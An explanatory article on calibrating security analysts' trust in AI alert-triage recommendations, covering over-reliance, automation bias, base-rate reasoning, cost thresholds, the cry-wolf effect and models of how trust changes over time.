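# Trust calibration between human analysts and AI recommendations in shared situational awareness

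## What does it mean for an analyst's trust in an AI to be calibrated?

Trust calibration is the matching of a person's trust in a machine to how well the machine performs. The idea developed in research on autopilots and industrial control rooms. It now matters to analysts, who watch incoming information, judge what it means and decide what to escalate or dismiss. AI systems recommend judgements or actions to many analysts, who may accept or reject them. Cyber intrusions and military threats move fast, so analysts have little time to check a recommendation before acting on it, and much depends on whether they trust the right ones.

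An analyst in a security operations centre, a team that monitors an organisation's computer systems for attacks and triages the alerts, might receive an alert that someone has logged in to an accountant's account from an address the account has never used. The AI marks the alert as harmless. To check, the analyst would have to pull up the login history, look at what the session did next and perhaps telephone the accountant. That might take ten minutes, and the queue is growing. She can either accept the AI's assessment and close the alert or take the time to check it.

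Her situation is common. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026), a paper on how such centres sort their alerts, draws on earlier qualitative studies in which analysts faced too many alerts, of inconsistent quality, with too little context to judge them. The paper links these conditions to fatigue and worse decisions.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

An analyst's trust is her attitude towards the AI. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), define it as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable to a bad one. Reliance is her behaviour, such as whether she closes an alert on the AI's verdict or checks the logs herself. The AI's trustworthiness is how well it performs on the case in front of her, regardless of what she thinks of it.

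Lee and See defined trust as an attitude to distinguish it from reliance, which is a behaviour. Earlier writers had defined trust variously as an expectation, a willingness to be vulnerable, and the risky state a person ends up in after depending on someone. To organise these definitions, Lee and See borrowed a scheme from the social psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions turn into behaviour if circumstances allow. Reliance can therefore depend on things other than trust. An analyst might click "accept" to close an alert only because forty more are waiting, and counting that click as trust would make the analyst appear to trust the AI strongly.

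Reliance can therefore change while trust stays the same. If her queue doubles, an analyst may accept a verdict that she would have checked an hour earlier, even though her opinion of the AI hasn't improved. People are also more likely to rely on a system when their trust in it exceeds their confidence in their own judgement, according to earlier research reviewed in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026). So an analyst who is less sure of her own judgement when tired may rely on the AI more without trusting it more. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), an interview study, describes students who relied heavily on AI despite having little trust in its answers. They complained of hallucinations (invented facts), shallow reasoning and bad mathematics, but used it partly because it was available. One said that it was the only option at two in the morning.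 Coursework is very different from investigating intruders, but analysts also work at night.

Trust can also change even when the AI does not. For example, an analyst's trust drops when a colleague tells her that the same product missed an intrusion at another company, although the product's verdicts are as good as they were before. Lee and See count reputation and gossip among the ordinary sources of trust.

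The reverse case, in which the AI gets worse, is harder to notice. Suppose attackers take up a technique that was absent from the AI's training data, and its verdicts become less accurate. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a review of research for the US military, uses the term concept drift for this growing mismatch between the situations a system was trained for and the ones it now encounters. A verdict of "harmless" looks the same on the screen as it did before, so the analyst's trust and reliance may both stay the same.

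### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Muir introduced the word "calibrate" to this field in 1987. Cancro, Pan and Foulds (2022), in *Tell Me Something That Will Help Me Trust You*, credit her with the original work and quote her requirement that a person supervising a machine "must learn to calibrate his trust". She meant that the person should match their trust to the machine's trustworthiness and use the machine accordingly. An analyst can meet one part of this requirement without the other. If she rightly doubts the AI's verdict on the accountant's login but closes the alert anyway because she is short of time, she has set her trust correctly but failed to act on it.

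Cancro and colleagues define trust calibration as something a person does case by case, because the accuracy figure in a product's documentation is rarely enough to decide whether to trust a particular output. Suppose the AI was right on 99% of its test cases. The analyst still cannot tell whether the alert in front of her is one of the errors. She also cannot tell whether the alert resembles the test cases, and if it does not, the 99% figure does not apply to it.

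Lee and See had already given this more structure, by separating three ways in which trust can fit or fail to fit a system. The simplest way to state them is to put trust and capability on the same scale. Let *t* be the chance the analyst would give that a verdict is right, and *c* the chance that it really is. (This flattens an attitude into a number, but it makes the distinctions easy to see.)

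Calibration, in Lee and See's narrow sense, is how closely the analyst's trust (*t*) matches the AI's capability (*c*). On a graph of trust against capability, a well-calibrated analyst falls on or near the diagonal. An analyst above the diagonal trusts the AI more than its performance warrants, and one below it trusts the AI less than its performance warrants.

Resolution is how much the analyst's trust (*t*) changes when the AI's capability (*c*) changes. If the AI's accuracy ranges from 60% on its worst kinds of case to 99% on its best, but the analyst's trust ranges only from 78% to 82%, her resolution is poor.

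An analyst's trust can be specific to the AI's individual functions and to particular times. With high functional specificity, she has a separate level of trust for each job the AI does, while low functional specificity means she has one level for the whole product. If a log feed fails at noon and the AI works from partial data until one o'clock, an analyst with high temporal specificity trusts it less for that hour. An analyst with low temporal specificity adjusts only to changes that last.

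An analyst's trust can match an AI's average accuracy and still be badly calibrated for particular kinds of alert. For example, an AI might be right on 95% of malware alerts but only 65% of stolen-credential alerts. If a shift brings 100 of each, the AI is right 80% of the time overall. An analyst who has watched it for months trusts every verdict at 80%, which matches its overall accuracy. She has time to check 40 of the 200 alerts, and we assume that a check always reveals the truth. Because she trusts every verdict equally, her trust doesn't help her choose which alerts to check, so she spreads her checks evenly. A second analyst, who knows the AI is weaker on credentials, spends all 40 checks on those alerts.

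| | Malware alerts | Credential alerts | Whole shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Wrong verdicts | 5 | 35 | 40 |
| Wrong verdicts caught, checks spread evenly | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| Wrong verdicts caught, all checks on credentials | 0 | 14 | 14 |

The figures are invented and the numbers of errors caught are averages, but the comparison holds for any AI that is more reliable on some tasks than others. Both analysts accept 160 verdicts unchecked and could truthfully report the same overall trust in the product, yet one catches nearly twice as many errors as the other. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), a paper on AI systems that explain their outputs, concludes that attempts to improve trust have to help people recognise when a system is reliable and when it is not, and that raising or lowering their average trust will not do that.

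Some evidence suggests that people drift towards the first analyst's habit. In Keller and Rice (2009), *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, 36 people watched two gauges during a simulated drone flight while doing a tracking task by hand. Each gauge had its own automated aid, and the two aids differed in reliability. Participants seemed to pool their experience of both aids into a single estimate for the whole system rather than judge each one separately. This does not prove that analysts do the same, since two similar gauges on one display are perhaps easier to lump together than malware and stolen passwords. But it suggests that functional specificity takes some effort, or some help from the display.

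Later writers tend to use "calibration" to include resolution and specificity. Cancro and colleagues, for example, treat it as a matter of individual cases. In this broader sense, now the usual one, calibrated trust matches the AI's trustworthiness and varies with it from case to case.

Even then, calibrated trust is useful only to an analyst who can do better than the AI on the cases she doubts. The table's figures hold only if a check always reveals the truth. If the stolen credentials that fool the AI also fool the analyst, her forty well-chosen checks catch nothing. The National Academies cite experiments in which better calibration did not by itself improve joint performance. One explanation they offer is that calibration makes no difference when the person and the system succeed and fail on the same cases.

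### Ways of going wrong

Over-reliance is following the AI when it is wrong, and its rate is the share of wrong recommendations that the analyst follows. In the invented shift above, the first analyst followed 32 of 40 wrong recommendations (80%) and the second followed 26 of 40 (65%). Under-reliance is rejecting the AI when it is right, and its rate is the share of right recommendations that the analyst rejects. Both analysts had an under-reliance rate of zero because they accepted every right recommendation, including those they spent time checking first. Lee and See describe a real case of under-reliance in which paper-mill operators refused to use automated controllers and so lost much of their potential benefit.

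These two terms describe outcomes, whereas automation bias describes how people decide. It is the tendency to let an automated cue replace one's own search for evidence. An analyst who accepts the AI's "harmless" label without checking the logs shows automation bias even if the alert is harmless. If she instead studies the logs carefully, finds them ambiguous, and wrongly sides with the AI, she has over-relied on it even though she searched for evidence herself.

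Complacency is a lapse of attention in which a person monitors an automated system less closely than its failures warrant. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed experiments on complacency and automation bias, which researchers had mostly studied separately. They found that complacency arises when people have several tasks at once and the manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention. A growing queue can create this competition.

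In *Automation*, a report to NASA on decision aids, Skitka distinguishes two forms of these errors. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong automated cue without verifying it, or despite evidence against it. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the system failed to flag it.

Errors of commission and omission are easy to confuse, as the opening example shows. If the accountant's login was an intrusion and the analyst closes the alert on the AI's verdict, she makes an error of commission because she acted on a wrong cue, even though the result is a missed attack. It would be an error of omission if she had stopped looking for anything the AI did not show her and so missed an intrusion that raised no alert. The over-reliance rate counts only errors of commission, since an attack that the AI never flagged leaves no recommendation to count.

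Skitka measured how often people overlook events that an automated aid misses and how often they follow its wrong instructions. Eighty students flew a simulated aircraft, using a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. Skitka told these students that the aid was imperfect and that the gauges and map were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid missed six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Students with the aid overlooked an average of 2.44 of the six events it missed, while students without an aid overlooked 0.18 of the same six. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, an over-reliance rate of about 65%, even though the gauges on the same screen were correct.

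Students who had the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, against 84 for those without it. Their score was very close to the aid's own 88, roughly what one would expect from people who simply went along with it.

In a questionnaire afterwards, the students estimated that the aid was about 81% reliable, both at announcing events and at giving correct instructions. The true figure was 94% for each, so they underrated the aid and over-relied on it in the same session. A belief about reliability is only one part of trust, but this result is hard to reconcile with the idea that people follow wrong advice simply because they overrate its source. The subjects were undergraduates earning course credit, who had nothing at stake and were operating a joystick with one hand, so the size of the effect may not carry over to trained analysts.

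In a second experiment by Skitka, training reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission, which is a reason to treat the two separately. Among 144 students, those given the usual instructions followed 3.84 of six wrong directives, while those taught about both kinds of error beforehand followed 2.59. Ordering students to verify every directive did not reliably help. The experiment found no remedy for errors of omission, and even adding a second crew member to help keep watch did not reduce them. A likely explanation is that students can see a wrong directive on the screen and become suspicious of it, but nothing prompts them to look for an event the aid has missed.

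### Situational awareness

To catch either kind of error, the analyst needs some awareness of the situation that doesn't depend on the AI's verdict. Mica Endsley's standard account, which the National Academies adopt, divides situational awareness into three levels: perceiving what is present, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next. In the opening case, the first level is seeing that the login came from a new address at a certain time. The second is realising that the accountant had logged in from the office eleven minutes earlier, so somebody else probably has the password. The third is anticipating that this person will look for unpaid invoices and try to redirect the money.

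When the AI labels an alert "harmless", it gives the analyst the second level of situational awareness, an understanding of what the data mean. If she accepts the label, she may never look at the data themselves, which is the first level, and then she has nothing of her own to check the label against. Trust affects awareness this way because it influences where people direct their attention, as the National Academies point out. An analyst who trusts the AI on credential alerts reads fewer login histories, so she has fewer chances to discover that the AI is bad at judging those alerts.

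Shared situational awareness is a common and correct understanding of the parts of a situation that team members both need. For example, an analyst and the engineer who will lock an account must agree on which account it is and when the trouble began, but neither needs everything on the other's screen. People disagree about whether the term means the same thing when one team member is an AI.

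## How much should an analyst rely on a recommendation?

Judging whether an analyst relies on an AI too much or too little requires a standard. In decision theory, the right level of reliance is the one that minimizes expected loss, counting missed attacks, needless escalations and the analyst's time. To apply this standard, she has to know how likely a recommendation is to be right. That depends partly on how good the AI is and partly on the base rate, the share of events it examines that are real threats.

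### What an alert is worth

Suppose an AI screens 10,000 events in a shift, 20 of which are real attacks. It flags 90% of the attacks and 2% of the harmless events. In effect, it recommends that the analyst escalate the flagged events to a senior colleague and leave the rest alone.

| | Real attacks | Harmless events | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | 200 | 218 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 9,780 | 9,782 |
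| Total | 20 | 9,980 | 10,000 |

Only 18 of the 218 alerts are real, or about 8%. The AI's silence is much more dependable, since it is wrong only about once in 4,900 events. Bayes' theorem gives the first figure directly. If *b* is the base rate, *d* the share of attacks that the AI flags and *a* the share of harmless events that it flags, the chance *p* that an alert is real is

*p* = *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*a*) = (0.002 × 0.9) / (0.002 × 0.9 + 0.998 × 0.02) ≈ 0.083

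Most of the alerts are false because harmless events outnumber attacks by about 500 to one, so the 2% of harmless events that the AI flags far outnumber the 90% of attacks that it flags. People tend to overlook this, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. The alerts are still informative, since each one raises the chance of an attack from 1 in 500 to 1 in 12. Overall accuracy is a poor guide to how much an analyst should rely on an alert, because the AI classifies about 98% of events correctly, while a program that never flagged anything would classify about 99.8% correctly.

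(Writers use "false alarm rate" both for the share of harmless events that set off an alert, here 2%, and for the share of alerts that are false, here 92%. The same AI can sound excellent or hopeless depending on which one they mean.)

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this reasoning to computer security. He imagined a small installation that logs a million records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which touches ten records. If a detector caught every intrusion and flagged one harmless record in 100,000, a third of its alerts would be false. If it flagged one in 1,000, only about 2% of its alerts would be real. Catching more attacks helps little compared with raising fewer false alarms. In the earlier example, catching all 20 attacks would raise the share of real alerts from 8% to 9%, whereas flagging 0.2% of harmless events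 instead of 2% would raise it to 47%.

Real figures can be worse. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed 115 million network alerts that the security operations centre of an American supercomputing facility received between 2018 and 2022. The centre received between 24,000 and 134,000 a day, and about 0.01% of them were linked to a successful attack. Most of the rest were not simple mistakes. At least 27% came from failed attacks, and 49% were "benign triggers", in which the system correctly detected what it was looking for but the activity had a legitimate explanation.

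### Acting without a check

Suppose first that the analyst has no time to investigate and must either escalate an alert or dismiss it. Let *f* be the cost of escalating a harmless event and *m* the cost of missing an attack. If she escalates, she wastes *f* whenever the alert is false, so her expected cost is (1 − *p*)*f*. If she dismisses it, her expected cost is *pm*. Escalating is cheaper when

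(1 − *p*)*f* < *pm*, which rearranges to *p* > *f* / (*f* + *m*)

If a missed attack is a hundred times worse than a false escalation (*f* = 1, *m* = 100), the threshold for escalating is 1/101, or about 1%. An alert with about an 8% chance of being real is well above that. The expected loss is about 0.92 from escalating it and about 8.3 from dismissing it, so the analyst should escalate.

This means she should follow a recommendation that is wrong eleven times out of twelve. If she does so all shift, she will follow all 200 wrong recommendations, an over-reliance rate of 100%, and still make the best decisions she can without a check. High over-reliance is therefore weak evidence of bad judgement when one kind of error is much worse than the other.

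The answer depends on those costs. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* uses the same rule to set the threshold but assumes that a missed attack is only ten times as costly as a false alarm, which puts the threshold at 9.1%. Under that assumption, the analyst should dismiss the same alerts that she should escalate when the ratio is a hundred to one. In the paper's simulation, which involved no analysts, a policy built on this threshold had a far lower total cost than policies that escalated only above 50% or 70% confidence. The result shows how much a badly placed threshold can add to the total cost, but it was nearly guaranteed, because the simulation scored every policy by the same costs that had set the winning threshold.

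### When a check is worth the time

Now let the analyst investigate before deciding, at a cost *k*, and assume that the investigation always reveals the truth. She then makes no errors and pays only *k*. Without the check she would take the cheaper of the two unchecked options, so checking pays when

*k* < the smaller of *pm* and (1 − *p*)*f*

For the alerts in the example, *pm* is 8.3 and (1 − *p*)*f* is 0.92. Checking is therefore worthwhile only if its cost is below about 0.92, slightly less than the cost of a false escalation. The next table shows how this limit changes with the chance that an event is an attack, with *f* and *m* unchanged.

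| Chance of a real attack | Best action without a check | Most that a check is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02% (the AI is silent) | Dismiss | 0.02 |
| 0.1% | Dismiss | 0.10 |
| 1% | Nearly a tie | 0.99 |
| 8% | Escalate | 0.92 |
| 50% | Escalate | 0.50 |
| 90% | Escalate | 0.10 |

A check is most useful near the threshold, where the analyst is least sure what to do, and of little use when the result would rarely change her decision. Investigating first saves less for an alert with a 50% chance of being real than for one with a 1% chance, even though the first looks more alarming, because she should escalate the 50% alert anyway. Silent events are hardly worth checking, because going through all 9,782 at five minutes each would take more than 800 hours and turn up two attacks.

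At five minutes each, checking the 218 alerts alone would take about 18 hours, and an eight-hour shift has room for only 96 checks. The cost of a check, *k*, is therefore more than five minutes of the analyst's pay, because it includes whatever else she could have done with the time. If the queue holds another alert that is worth 0.95 to check, checking this one costs her at least 0.95. That is more than 0.92, so she should follow the AI on this alert without checking it. A longer queue raises *k* for every alert in it, so an analyst who accepts more recommendations unchecked on a busy day may be behaving rationally. It would take experiments to find out whether people respond to time limits this sensibly.

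If she escalates all 122 alerts she cannot check, she sends on about 112 false alarms, at a cost of 112. If she leaves them in the queue, she has in effect dismissed them, and the ten or so real attacks among them cost about 1,000. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines an "uninvestigated rate" as the share of alerts on which nobody reaches a decision. In this shift the rate would be 56%, and under these costs almost all the damage would come from the uninvestigated alerts.

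If her senior colleagues are also overloaded, each false escalation takes their time from other important work, so *f* rises. Once *f* passes about nine, the 8% alerts fall below the threshold and she should start dismissing them instead of escalating them.

### What the rule takes for granted

The analyst needs to know the AI's error rates, but misses are especially hard to count because an attack that raises no alert is discovered only if someone finds it another way. Yang and colleagues could count them because the centre had written forensic reports on successful attacks against it. Network alerts could not have detected 4 of the 11 attacks that fell within the period. Eleven cases give only a rough estimate of the miss rate, but it is much higher than the 10% in the example.

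The analyst also needs to know how much harm each kind of error does. Whether she should escalate an alert with an 8% chance of being a real attack depends on whether a missed attack is ten or a hundred times worse than a false escalation, and few organisations could say which. The harm from errors on separate alerts may also not add up. In one intrusion that Yang and colleagues reconstructed, a single compromised server set off more than a thousand alerts, so an analyst who dismissed one but acted on the next would have done little harm.

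The result depends most on the assumption that checks are perfect. Suppose the analyst never escalates a false alarm after investigating but wrongly clears one real attack in ten. Her expected cost with a check is then *k* plus a tenth of *pm*, or *k* + 0.83. Escalating without checking has an expected cost of 0.92, so checking is now better only if *k* is less than 0.09. If she wrongly clears more than about one real attack in nine, escalating every alert unchecked would be better even if *k* were zero.

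That is a demanding standard for a novice. In *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*, Layman and Roden (2023) asked volunteers, many of them from computer security courses, to act as junior analysts and sort alarms about logins from two distant cities. The typical participant wrongly dismissed about 15% of the real alarms. Participants spent about twenty seconds on each alarm, and an experienced analyst with five minutes for each would presumably do better.

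### Following alerts and depending on silence

An analyst can rely on the AI by acting when it raises an alert and by staying passive while it is silent. Meyer, in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004), calls the first compliance and the second reliance. Since "reliance" usually covers both, "following alerts" and "depending on silence" are clearer terms. Skitka's errors of commission arise from following alerts, and errors of omission from depending on silence.

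In Meyer's analysis, how readily a person follows alerts should depend only on the chance that an alert is real, and how much she relies on silence should depend only on the chance that silence means safety. False alarms mainly lower the first chance, and misses mainly lower the second. If the AI in the example flagged 4% of harmless events instead of 2%, the share of alerts that are real would fall by half, to about 4%, but its silence would be about as reliable as before. If it missed 40% of attacks instead of 10%, its silence would be wrong four times as often, about once in 1,200 events, while the share of alerts that are real would fall only from 8% to 6%.

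Whoever sets up the AI can usually trade false alarms for misses, or the reverse, by changing how much evidence it needs before it raises an alert. *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems* (Ulvila and Gaffney, 2003) shows how to choose the setting with the lowest expected cost. The best setting also depends on how people react to each kind of error, which several experiments have measured.

In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) tracked the eyes of 39 student pilots as they flew a simulated drone, searched for ground targets and watched gauges for system failures. Some pilots had no aid, while others had one meant to sound an alert when a system failed. The aid was either perfect, prone to false alarms or prone to misses. Both imperfect versions were about 60% reliable, and the researchers told pilots which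 kind of error to expect.

The pilots' eye movements largely matched Meyer's predictions. During busy periods, pilots with the perfect aid took 4.5 seconds to look at the gauges after an alert, and those with the miss-prone aid took 4.0. Pilots with the false-alarm-prone aid took 16 seconds, hardly faster than pilots with no aid, who took 19 seconds from the failure itself. While their aid was silent, pilots with the miss-prone aid spent 18.6% of their time looking at the gauges, compared with 5.7% for those with the perfect aid. Both imperfect aids made pilots worse at catching failures under high workload. Pilots caught 92% of failures without any aid, 58% with the miss-prone one and 42% with the false-alarm-prone one. These percentages are rough because each pilot met only ten failures.

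A year later, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, ran more trials to test whether the two kinds of error have separate effects. Thirty-two students used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target while also watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. Half of the 80 trials contained a failure. One imperfect aid caught all 40 failures but also gave 32 false alarms, while the other gave no false alarms but missed 32 failures. The students again knew which kind of error to expect.

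| | Perfect aid | Prone to false alarms | Prone to misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with true alerts | 96% | 93% | 100% |
| Time to respond on those trials | 0.41 s | 1.69 s | 0.37 s |
| Agreed with false alerts | – | 35% | – |
| Agreed with silence when nothing was wrong | 93% | 92% | 82% |
| Agreed with silence during a failure | – | – | 5% |

Misses had the effect the theory predicts. Students with the miss-prone aid stopped relying on its silence but followed its alerts at once, which was sensible because those alerts were always right. False alarms had a wider effect. The aid that gave false alarms never missed a failure, so students could safely have ignored the gauge until the aid sounded. But even on trials when it stayed silent, they did worse at the joystick task than students with the perfect aid, which suggests that they were still watching the gauge. They were also worse at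 telling failures from normal readings than students with no aid.

Dixon and colleagues suggest several reasons. Frequent alerts may be distracting, or students may have looked at the gauge early to prepare for the next alert. False alarms are also more noticeable than misses, so they may lower a person's trust in the whole system. That would resemble how people pooled two aids in Keller and Rice's experiment.

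Each imperfect aid in this experiment was perfect in one respect, which may have produced the lopsided result. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler tested this in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* (2012), using aids that made both kinds of error. Sixty students looked for the digit 3 in grainy images after seeing a red cue ("threat") or a green one ("no threat"). Changing how often green cues were right, from 75% to 95%, had no detectable effect on how readily students followed red ones. But when red cues were right only 75% of the time, students gave green cues no weight, even though green cues were right 90% of the time.

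The lopsided effect therefore remains. Noticeability doesn't easily explain it here, because every trial showed a cue and every answer got feedback. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that people may fear misses more than false alarms, and so stop relying on silence as soon as they doubt the system for any reason. The students also relied on the aid too little on this simple task, since they would have scored better by following the cues without looking at the images.

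### The cry-wolf effect

People who hear too many false alarms may respond slowly to a true one, or ignore it. Axelsson expected this in computer security. He argued from research in power stations and factories that most operators would lose faith in a device long before half its alarms were false, but noted that nobody had yet tested this in intrusion detection.

The two simulator experiments support him in part. People with the false-alarm-prone aids responded late to true alerts, and in the drone simulation they missed many of them. Some of the delay was probably deliberate checking, since Wickens and colleagues estimate that their pilots spent about 7.5 seconds examining the gauges after first looking at them. When only half the alerts are real and the evidence is on the same screen, a short check is often the right choice under the cost rule. Ignoring alerts altogether can also be justified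 under the rule if the chance that they are real falls below the threshold.

But people don't seem to apply a threshold. Layman and Roden review earlier experiments in which participants learned that an alarm was right 25%, 50% or 75% of the time and then responded to roughly that share of alarms. When the consequences of each kind of error are fixed and the alarms can't be checked, the best policy is to respond to all of them or to none. In Meyer's *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), students instead over-relied on warnings and kept responding to ones that carried no information.

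Layman and Roden's experiment is the most direct test in computer security of the cry-wolf effect, in which frequent false alarms make people more likely to dismiss real ones. One group saw 25 real alarms and 25 false ones, and the other saw 7 real and 43 false. Neither group was told how reliable the system was or whether their answers were correct. The median participant caught 83% of the real alarms in the first group and 86% in the second. The average was lower in the second group, at 69% compared with 78%, but the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. With about 25 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

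The second group took about 40% longer. Its median precision, the share of escalated alarms that were real, was 33%, compared with 80% in the first group. Layman and Roden read this as a decline in performance, but most of the difference is probably due to how few real alarms the second group had to find. With the same skill, the first group would have reached only about 39% precision on the second group's alarms. Both groups classified about three quarters of their alarms correctly. One participant in the second group admitted escalating more alarms than seemed justified "so that a threat would not go unnoticed", which is how someone should act if they consider missed threats very harmful.

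Evidence from real air traffic control also counts against a general cry-wolf effect. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined radar tracks around 497 alerts that two aircraft might come too close, 47% of which were false. Facilities with more false alerts did not have more missed or delayed responses to true ones. Controllers had often acted before the alert sounded, so they were evidently tracking the traffic themselves. Ignored alerts are not good evidence of distrust in any case. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* found that controllers did not respond to most of the alerts it examined, many of which were very brief.

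A plausible way to reconcile the findings is that false alarms do most harm to people who are busy with another task and have no view of the situation apart from the alarm. The drone pilots were in that position. The controllers were already watching the traffic, and Layman and Roden's participants only had to sort alarms. However, no experiment here varied those conditions directly.

It is also unclear how far these results apply to workplaces where real alerts are extremely rare. Layman and Roden cite an earlier phishing study by Sawyer and Hancock in which detection suffered only when 99% of the emails were harmless. In Layman and Roden's own experiment, one alert in seven was real even in the harder condition, and the session lasted an hour. The centre that Yang and colleagues studied recorded a successful attack about once every four or five months.

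## How does trust form and change over a run of recommendations?

The cost rule assumes that the analyst knows how reliable the AI is. In practice, she has to learn this from experience, one recommendation at a time, and her opinion keeps changing.

Hoff and Bashir (2015) sorted the influences on an analyst's trust in automation into three layers, a scheme the National Academies also describe. Dispositional trust is her lasting tendency to trust automation in general. It varies with culture, age, gender and other factors, as Zhang et al. note in a study of self-driving vehicles. Situational trust depends on present circumstances, such as how busy she is and how serious a mistake would be. Learned trust comes from what she knows of this particular system, including what colleagues have told her and what she has seen it do.

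Only learned trust responds to the AI's own performance, so calibration depends mostly on how well people learn. Disposition seems to explain less than expected. When highly reliable automation fails, people's trust tends to split into a high cluster and a low one, and the National Academies report that differences in disposition do not explain this split well.

### Drift and lasting doubt

Malamas and Koutras (2026), in *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences*, saw a similar split in simulated alert triage. Participants worked alone through a fixed sequence of alerts, some clearly harmless, some clearly malicious, and others borderline or deliberately misleading. For each alert, an AI recommended a priority and a severity, with a brief explanation and wording that hinted at a level of confidence. The researchers avoided describing the AI as either reliable or unreliable. They logged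 every decision, how long it took and whether it went against the AI, and occasionally asked participants to explain their reasoning aloud.

Some participants came to accept the AI's recommendations almost automatically. They decided faster as the session went on, overrode the AI less often, and described their later decisions as "obvious" or "straightforward". Others, who had met misleading recommendations early, stayed sceptical. They kept checking the AI's output by hand and often overrode it, even after its recommendations had improved. A few switched between the two approaches depending on how critical or unclear an alert seemed. Habits tended to last once formed, and a serious failure was more likely to change them than a gradual improvement.

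Participants also accepted firmly worded recommendations more often than hedged ones, and several mentioned the AI's tone when they explained why. Firm wording sometimes persuaded even the sceptics, who took cautious wording as confirmation of their doubts. Long runs of confident recommendations sped up the drift towards acceptance. Participants also tended to follow recommendations that stood out visually, although they rarely mentioned this.

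These findings are weak evidence. Malamas and Koutras give no sample size, statistical test or effect size, so a reader cannot tell how many people showed each pattern. Not all the participants were professional analysts. It is also hard to attribute the lasting doubt to early errors, because everyone saw the same alerts in the same order, and the people who drifted into acceptance had met the same early errors as the sceptics. The difference must have come from the participants, perhaps from who noticed the errors. The effect of wording is similarly hard to isolate, since nobody saw the same alert phrased in two ways.

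### Trust as a running tally

A simple model helps to separate the immediate effect of an early error from any lasting one. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, treat trust as a tally of successes and failures. They describe a person's trust with a beta distribution, a standard way to represent uncertainty about a number between 0 and 1. It has two parameters, *α* for successes and *β* for failures, and the predicted level of trust is its mean:

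trust = *α* / (*α* + *β*)

Each success adds a fixed amount *u* to *α*, and each failure adds a fixed amount *v* to *β*. Earlier research found that failures usually affect trust more than successes do, so *v* is usually larger than *u*.

Suppose an analyst starts with *α* = 2 and *β* = 2, which puts her trust at 0.5. She adds 1 to *α* for each success and 4 to *β* for each failure. After nine right verdicts and one wrong one, *α* is 11 and *β* is 6, so her trust is 11/17, or 0.65, even though the AI was right 90% of the time.

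More experience would hardly close that gap. If the AI is right with probability *r*, trust in this model eventually settles at

*ru* / (*ru* + (1 − *r*)*v*) = 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.4) ≈ 0.69

Trust settles at *r* only if failures and successes have equal weight, so someone who gives failures extra weight will always trust a fairly reliable system less than its record warrants. The serious consequences of errors do not justify the extra weight, because the cost rule already includes them in the threshold for action. An analyst who also lowers her estimate of the AI's accuracy is counting those consequences twice.

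The table shows the analyst's trust through the same ten verdicts in two orders. Her trust ends at the same level no matter when the failure occurs.

| | After 1 verdict | After 5 | After 9 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The wrong verdict comes first | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| The wrong verdict comes last | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.65 |

An early failure keeps her trust low for most of the run, but both analysts end with exactly the same level of trust because addition gives the same total in any order. This version of the model therefore cannot explain why early errors would do lasting damage.

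The published model doesn't explain it either. It adds a separate starting point and separate weights for each person, which Guo and Yang estimate from that person's trust ratings and from data on earlier users. Two people can therefore react differently to the same record, but each person's predicted trust still depends only on how many successes and failures she has seen.

Guo and Yang tested the model on data from 39 people who steered four simulated drones while looking for threats in the drones' images, with help from an automated detector that was 70%, 80% or 90% reliable. The participants rated their trust after each of 100 trials. The model used each person's first ten ratings and every tenth rating after that to predict the rest. Its typical error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 and 0.139 for two older models that Guo and Yang had adapted to use the same information.

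For most people, the fitted weight was larger for failures than for successes. However, not everyone based their trust on a running count of successes and failures. Some people's trust swung up and down far more than the model predicted, and four people reported very low trust almost throughout, whatever the detector did.

### Do early errors do lasting damage?

Nourani, King and Ragan (2020), in *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, ran the comparison that Malamas and Koutras's design left out. They tested 116 people, some of them novices and others with at least a year of university courses in entomology. Everyone saw the same 40 photographs of insects and other arthropods, each with a label from a simulated image classifier. Nineteen labels were right and 21 were wrong. Some participants saw all the right labels first, and others saw all the wrong ones first. They rated their trust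 from 1 to 7 after every five photographs, or about every two minutes.

People with training who saw the wrong labels first had lower average trust than any other group, while those who saw the right labels first changed their ratings the most. Novices had fairly high trust in the classifier in either order, and Nourani and colleagues attributed this to the novices' inability to spot its errors.

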